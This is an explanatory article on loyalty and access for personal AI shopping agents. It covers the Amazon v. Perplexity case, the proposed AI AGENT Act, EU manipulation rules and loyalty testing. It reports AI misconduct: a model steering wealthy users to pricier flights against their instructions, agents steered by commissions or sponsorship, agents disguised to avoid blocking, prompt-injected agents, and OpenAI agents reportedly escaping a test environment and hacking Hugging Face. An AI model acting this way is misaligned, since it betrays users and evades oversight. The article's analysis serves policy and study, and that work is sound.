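Such an agent is of little use if shops and banks can block it. Most people will keep using agents that a company controls, and the law could require those agents to be loyal to their users. In the United States, a lawsuit between Amazon and the AI start-up Perplexity concerns access, and a Senate bill, the AI AGENT Act, covers both access and loyalty.

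### Advocates and platform agents

A lawyer represents one side, whereas a matchmaker works between two and may care mostly about the fee. Kapoor and colleagues describe today's big platforms as self-interested go-betweens that also set the rules for everyone else. They expect most personal agents to work the same way, because the platform companies already have the users and data and need a return on the billions they have spent on AI.

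They think this would be worse than targeted advertising, which most people ignore. A platform agent could know its user "like a close friend" and adapt each suggestion to them. Since the agent does the browsing, the user would also have fewer chances to notice. They would also find it hard to switch.

To make advocates possible, Kapoor and colleagues want governments to provide broad access to computing power and to capable models that no platform owns. They also want open standards, including shared protocols, credentials that link each agent to someone accountable, and clearinghouses that check agents' transactions for fraud and collusion. Finally, they want regulators to stop platforms from shutting out competitors, for example by forbidding platforms to block agents from their websites.

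They admit that nobody has found a way to make an agent reliably loyal, and that a company that builds advocates might later change its strategy. The experiment on rich and poor users supports the first point, because an open model also steered wealthy users towards more expensive flights. Giving users control removes the provider's financial motive, but the model keeps the tendencies it picked up in training.

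Another difficulty is that many open models failed most of Liu's booking tests. For now, people who want an agent that no company controls may have to accept one that makes more mistakes.

### Whether a shop can refuse a customer's agent

Perplexity released its Comet browser in 2025. Comet runs on the user's own computer, as Chrome does, and includes an optional agent called the Assistant. When a user asks the Assistant to find something on Amazon, it takes screenshots of the page, sends them to Perplexity's servers, and receives instructions on how to navigate the site (Judge Smith, 2026, in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*).

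Before the release, Amazon had told Perplexity's chief executive that it would not allow this. Browsers normally send websites a short text that identifies the software, but Perplexity chose not to use that text to show that an agent was active. Doing so would have let Amazon block the Assistant.

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. The federal law applies to anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, so the dispute was about who was accessing Amazon's computers and whose permission they needed.

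The Assistant acts autonomously and Perplexity's servers direct it, so Amazon argued that Perplexity itself was entering Amazon's store. It relied on an earlier case in which the same appeals court held a company liable for continuing to send messages through Facebook users' accounts after Facebook had told it to stop. Amazon also argued that the Assistant created security risks and might not pick the best price or delivery option. Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025) reports Amazon's view that such apps should operate openly and respect a business's decision not to take part.

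Perplexity argued that the customer's own browser connected to Amazon's servers and that no Perplexity computer ever did. It compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari, which can fill in a customer's address and card details at checkout. It also accused Amazon of wanting to promote its own AI tools and "bombard" users with ads (Atkins, 2026, *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*).

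On 9 March 2026 the trial judge granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary ban while the case continues, on the grounds that Perplexity needed Amazon's authorisation even if customers had given theirs, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, put the ban on hold the following week, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported. On 4 August it lifted the ban.

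Smith wrote for the court that the user accesses Amazon, using the Assistant as a tool. Perplexity receives screenshots and sends instructions, but on the evidence so far this did not amount to entering Amazon's computers. The law is also primarily criminal, so courts resolve real ambiguity in favour of the defendant. Under Amazon's reading, customers might have committed a crime by helping Perplexity get in. The court also found the evidence of harm weak. Only one of the security risks that Amazon's expert described involved a shopping website, and that website wasn't Amazon.

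The court decided only what "access" means in the two computer laws. It left open whether Perplexity could be liable for the Assistant's actions on other grounds, and noted in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service.

The reasoning may not protect Muse or Dots either. Both browse from computers that Meta and OpenAI run in the cloud, so neither company could argue, as Perplexity did, that its computers never contact the shop. A court might still decide that the user, not the company, is accessing the site, but it would have to do so on different facts.

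Amazon asked the full appeals court to reconsider, calling the Assistant "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court left its ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

Amazon then turned to contract law. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that Amazon began blocking Muse on 20 September, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the agent. In a popup, Amazon told customers that an unauthorised agent violated the conditions of use they had agreed to. Amazon complains that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta had said at launch that Muse can't see passwords.

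On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint against Perplexity, accusing it of telling the appeals court something that evidence from its own servers contradicted. The August ruling depended on evidence about how Comet works, so new evidence could change the result.

If Amazon relies on its contract with customers, they are in a weaker position than in the hacking case, because they agreed to its conditions. Amazon could presumably close the account of anyone who keeps sending an agent. Few people would risk losing years of purchase history and saved addresses for a more convenient way to shop.

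Amazon's request that agents identify themselves seems reasonable, since a shop has to detect fraud and deal with mistaken orders. But identification also makes it easy for a shop to block an agent, perhaps because the agent compares prices elsewhere. As long as shops can block every agent that identifies itself, providers have a reason to disguise theirs.

### What the AI AGENT Act would require

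The AI AGENT Act would break this deadlock by giving agents a right of entry if they register and accept certain duties. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, released a draft (Office of Senator Mark Warner, *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, 2026) on 29 June 2026 and introduced the bill as S. 5051 on 21 July. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) describes the same main parts in the introduced bill as appear in the draft, although individual clauses may have changed.

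**The right to delegate.** The draft would let users of a large online platform appoint one or more agents to manage their shopping, posts and account settings "on the same terms as a user". A platform counts as large if it had more than 50 million American customers or subscribers in any month of the past year. The definition includes shops, social networks, personal finance services and AI services, so ChatGPT would probably have to admit rival agents too.

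**Access for agents.** These platforms would have to maintain an interface that agents can use on fair and nondiscriminatory terms. They could set security standards and charge for heavy use in proportion to its cost, but they couldn't give their own agents a better interface. A platform that refused an agent on security or privacy grounds would have to give its reasons to the agent's provider and the FTC, and the provider could appeal. Amazon could therefore refuse an unregistered agent, but it couldn't refuse a registered one merely for competing with Alexa.

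**Registration and certification.** Providers would have to register with the FTC before their agents used these interfaces. They could first attest to their own compliance, which the FTC or an independent certifier would then evaluate within 180 days. A certified provider would be presumed to comply, though the FTC could rebut this with evidence. No certifier could get most of its revenue from a single provider, but a certifier paid by ten providers might still lose business by being strict.

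The bill would give the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) 180 days to identify or write technical standards for verifying an agent's identity, limiting and revoking its authority, and recording its actions. This is close to what Kapoor and colleagues asked for, but the bill would not provide the public models and computing power they also wanted.

The draft's main duties apply to the agent itself. The table shows what each might mean for an agent that chooses health insurance.

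| Duty in the June draft | What it might mean when choosing insurance |
|---|---|
| Protect the user's data | Keep prescriptions and bank statements secure |
| Never benefit at the user's expense, cause foreseeable harm, or go against the user's directions or reasonable expectations | Don't pick a worse plan because it pays a commission |
| Use data only as the service requires, and never for advertising, behavioural profiling or sale | Check drug coverage, but don't tell a drug company about the diagnosis |
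| Act with the care and skill of a prudent person | Check whether the plan covers the user's doctor |
| Keep real-time records that the user can see | Show which forms it submitted and when |
| Pass its authority to another agent only with the user's specific consent | Ask before letting an insurer's agent complete the application |

Users could not waive these duties through a contract, terms of service or any form of consent. This would be a large change, because a company can now usually do what it likes with data once the user has clicked "agree".

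The limits on data would legally require Meta to keep Muse's conversations out of its advertising systems, as it has promised. They might also affect Muse's notes about when a user responds best to nudges, which could be used to help the user or to sell things. The draft bans behavioural profiling alongside "any other secondary commercial purpose", which suggests that it would allow a profile used only to help the user, but not one used for selling.

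The draft's definition of user data covers information about any specific person, not just the user. Facts about Maya in her friend's mailbox would therefore also be off limits to advertisers. But the agent would owe its duties to the friend, and only the friend could ask for the agent's records.

### A commission on an insurance plan

Suppose an agent finds two insurance plans with identical coverage, one for $380 a month and one for $420. The insurer behind the second plan pays the agent's provider $300 for each new customer. The agent recommends the second plan, and the user pays an extra $480 a year.

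This looks like a clear breach of the draft, even if the provider's terms mention that it "may earn a commission". The draft forbids actions that benefit "the custodial user agent", which it defines as software, while the commission goes to the company. A court would probably treat the two as one, since software can't itself benefit from the $300. Even if it didn't, the recommendation would still go against what the user could reasonably expect.

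The case is harder when the plan that pays the commission is also the best plan. The user then loses nothing, and the draft doesn't ban commissions outright. Its clause on fees expressly allows providers to charge users but doesn't mention payments from sellers. The user would have to trust that the agent would have chosen the same plan without the commission. The agent's records might not help, because they have to cover the actions it took but don't have to cover the plans it left out.

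The wealth experiment raises a similar difficulty. Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended more expensive flights to rich users who had asked for the cheapest. The draft would forbid this because it went against their directions, even though nobody profited. When a rich user asks only for a flight, it is much less clear what they can reasonably expect.

The draft also may not cover every personal agent. It defines a custodial user agent as one that the user has authorised to deal with a large platform in a "transparent" way, so an agent that deals only with small insurers' websites may owe no duties. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the bill doesn't address agents that control the user's browser and act as the user, as Comet does. A provider could therefore argue that the registration and loyalty duties don't apply to its disguised agent. The bill would be better if it applied the duties to every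 personal agent, however the agent enters a website.

### Disclosure or loyalty

Genasci Smith and colleagues argue in the Stanford brief that disclosure isn't enough and that developers should be fiduciaries, with a duty of loyalty to their users. The insurance example supports their argument. A user who reads a notice about commissions learns that the provider has a conflict of interest, but not that the conflict has just cost them $480. To find that out, they would have to compare the plans again, which is the work they had delegated. In the eBook experiment, labeling sponsored recommendations also did little to reduce their influence.

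A duty of loyalty puts the burden on the company, which can see every option the agent rejected. Placing the duty on the developer also makes it clearer who has to pay. Under the draft, the agent owes the duties, and its provider must take reasonable measures to make it comply. In enforcement, a pattern of violations by the agent counts against the provider. But the FTC would count each affected user as a separate violation when setting a fine, so a provider whose agent steered 10,000 people to a worse plan could face a very large one.

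The law already requires something similar of human financial advisers, although it is less strict about consent. American investment advisers owe their clients duties of care and loyalty under the Investment Advisers Act of 1940, but they can keep many conflicts of interest if they disclose them fully and get the client's informed consent. Under a separate rule, in force since 2020, brokers must act in a customer's best interest when they recommend an investment, but they can still earn commissions.

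Under the AI AGENT Act, a user's consent could not excuse a recommendation that benefits the agent at the user's expense. This stricter rule makes some sense, because a person who hires a financial adviser can ask about conflicts before making one large decision, while a personal agent makes hundreds of small decisions under terms that almost nobody has read.

### Objections to the bill

**Conflicting duties.** In *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019), the law professors Lina Khan and David Pozen argued that a company can't easily be loyal to its users when its directors also owe duties to shareholders and its business depends on advertising. This is a serious problem for Meta but a smaller one for a provider funded by subscriptions. Banks and law firms also earn profits while owing duties to their clients.

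A conflict also arises when one company's agents represent users on both sides of a deal. A landlord and a tenant might both use dots to negotiate the same lease, and OpenAI would owe loyalty to each of them. A human lawyer normally can't represent both sides of a negotiation. The duties listed in the draft don't cover this situation, although it will be common if a few companies provide most agents. In Anthropic's office market, Claude represented every buyer and seller.

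**Uncertain liability.** Davis Wright Tremaine gives the example of someone who asks an agent to "book a good hotel in New York" and gets a much more expensive room than expected. The bill doesn't settle whether the user, the hotel, the booking platform or the provider should bear the loss. The duty of care would help if the agent had been careless, but fining the provider wouldn't determine who pays the hotel. The problem is worse when a prompt injection has misled the agent, because the only party at fault may be an attacker nobody can find.

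Five days before Warner introduced the bill, Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, announced that AI agents had hacked into part of its systems. OpenAI then reported that the agents were its own and had escaped from a test environment. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, about 700 agents carried out the attack. Warner cited the incident to support his proposals. It is also a reason a platform might hesitate to give agents a new way to access its systems.

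These were not shopping agents, and they didn't need permission to get in. Registration should make ordinary agents easier to identify and block. But it wouldn't stop an attacker from taking over a registered agent, and a platform may be slower to suspect an agent with a valid credential.

**Lost advertising revenue.** An agent that acts only for its user would ignore most advertisements and impulse offers, and its provider couldn't use the agent's data to target new ones. Davis Wright Tremaine expects this to push providers towards subscriptions and flat fees. That would remove much of the temptation to steer users, but it could also end good free agents, leaving people who can't pay with worse ones. The loss to shops and websites is a weaker objection, since people aren't obliged to look at advertisements.

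**Existing law.** Some of what the bill forbids is already illegal. The FTC can act against a provider that deceives its customers, and the law of agency might one day apply to AI. State laws generally require anyone who sells insurance to have a licence and forbid insurers to pay commissions to sellers without one, so the $300 payment might be unlawful already. But licensing rules like these cover only particular professions, and no comparable rule applies to an agent that takes a commission for choosing a plumber or a hotel. Existing law also gives a user's agent no right to use an online shop if the owner objects.

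The bill went to the Senate's commerce committee. It will lapse if it hasn't passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so someone will probably have to reintroduce it next year.

### Testing whether an agent is loyal

Certifiers would need a way to measure loyalty, and each existing test covers only part of it. Huang and colleagues measured how much an agent reveals to the other side, and Priyanshu and colleagues measured whether it treats rich and poor users differently. An agent could do well on both tests and still favour plans that pay a commission.

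Loyal Agent Evals, a set of 47 scenarios, tests loyalty more directly. Agents sometimes refused to act, and refusals are hard to score because an agent that refuses can't betray its user but can't help them either. If it refuses to cancel a policy before it renews, for example, the user may lose money.

Forty-seven scenarios are enough to detect frequent disloyalty in an agent, but not occasional disloyalty. An agent that favours its provider in one decision out of 50 has about a 39% chance (0.98⁴⁷) of passing all 47. With 300 scenarios, the chance is well below 1%.

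A certifier could test whether commissions affect an agent's recommendations in the way Salvi and colleagues tested for sponsorship. It would attach a commission to a randomly chosen insurance plan in each of several thousand requests, then count how often the agent recommended that plan. If the commission made no difference, the agent would recommend the plan no more often than chance predicts. The provider would have to let the certifier use the same instructions and payment data that its customers' agents use.

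### European rules on manipulation

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans some manipulation by AI. It has applied since February 2025, and companies that violate it face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Kapoor and colleagues pointed to it as a possible protection against platform agents, but thought it highly unlikely that the United States would pass a comparable law.

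The ban applies only if a system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the aim or effect of distorting someone's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The person must also then make a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause "significant harm".

The last condition, that the harm be significant, excludes many cases. A chatbot that persuades someone to buy a mediocre novel may meet every other condition, but the harm is too small. A health plan that costs $480 a year too much is a borderline case. According to the Act's preamble, harm can accumulate over time, and the article also covers harm to a group, so a company that steered a million customers would be easier to pursue than one that steered ten. It is still unclear how much each customer would have to lose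 for the harm to count as significant.

The word "purposefully" is also a difficulty, because it fits an agent instructed to promote options that earn a commission better than it fits a model that learned in training to show rich people more expensive flights. The ban does not cover rational persuasion, even when it leads to a bad decision.

Other European rules don't require significant harm. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 forbids misleading or aggressive practices that are likely to make an average consumer buy something they otherwise wouldn't. The Insurance Distribution Directive requires those who sell insurance to act in their customers' best interests and disclose how they are paid. An agent that arranges insurance for a commission could well fall under that directive, so the user in the insurance example may have better protection in Europe than in most of the United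 States.

The European Commission plans to strengthen consumer law with a Digital Fairness Act. It would deal with manipulative interface designs, addictive features and personalisation that exploits people's weaknesses, all of which could matter for personal agents. In its work programme, the Commission scheduled the proposal for the last quarter of 2026. The European Parliament and the member states would then have to agree on a text, which often takes more than a year, and companies usually get further time to comply.
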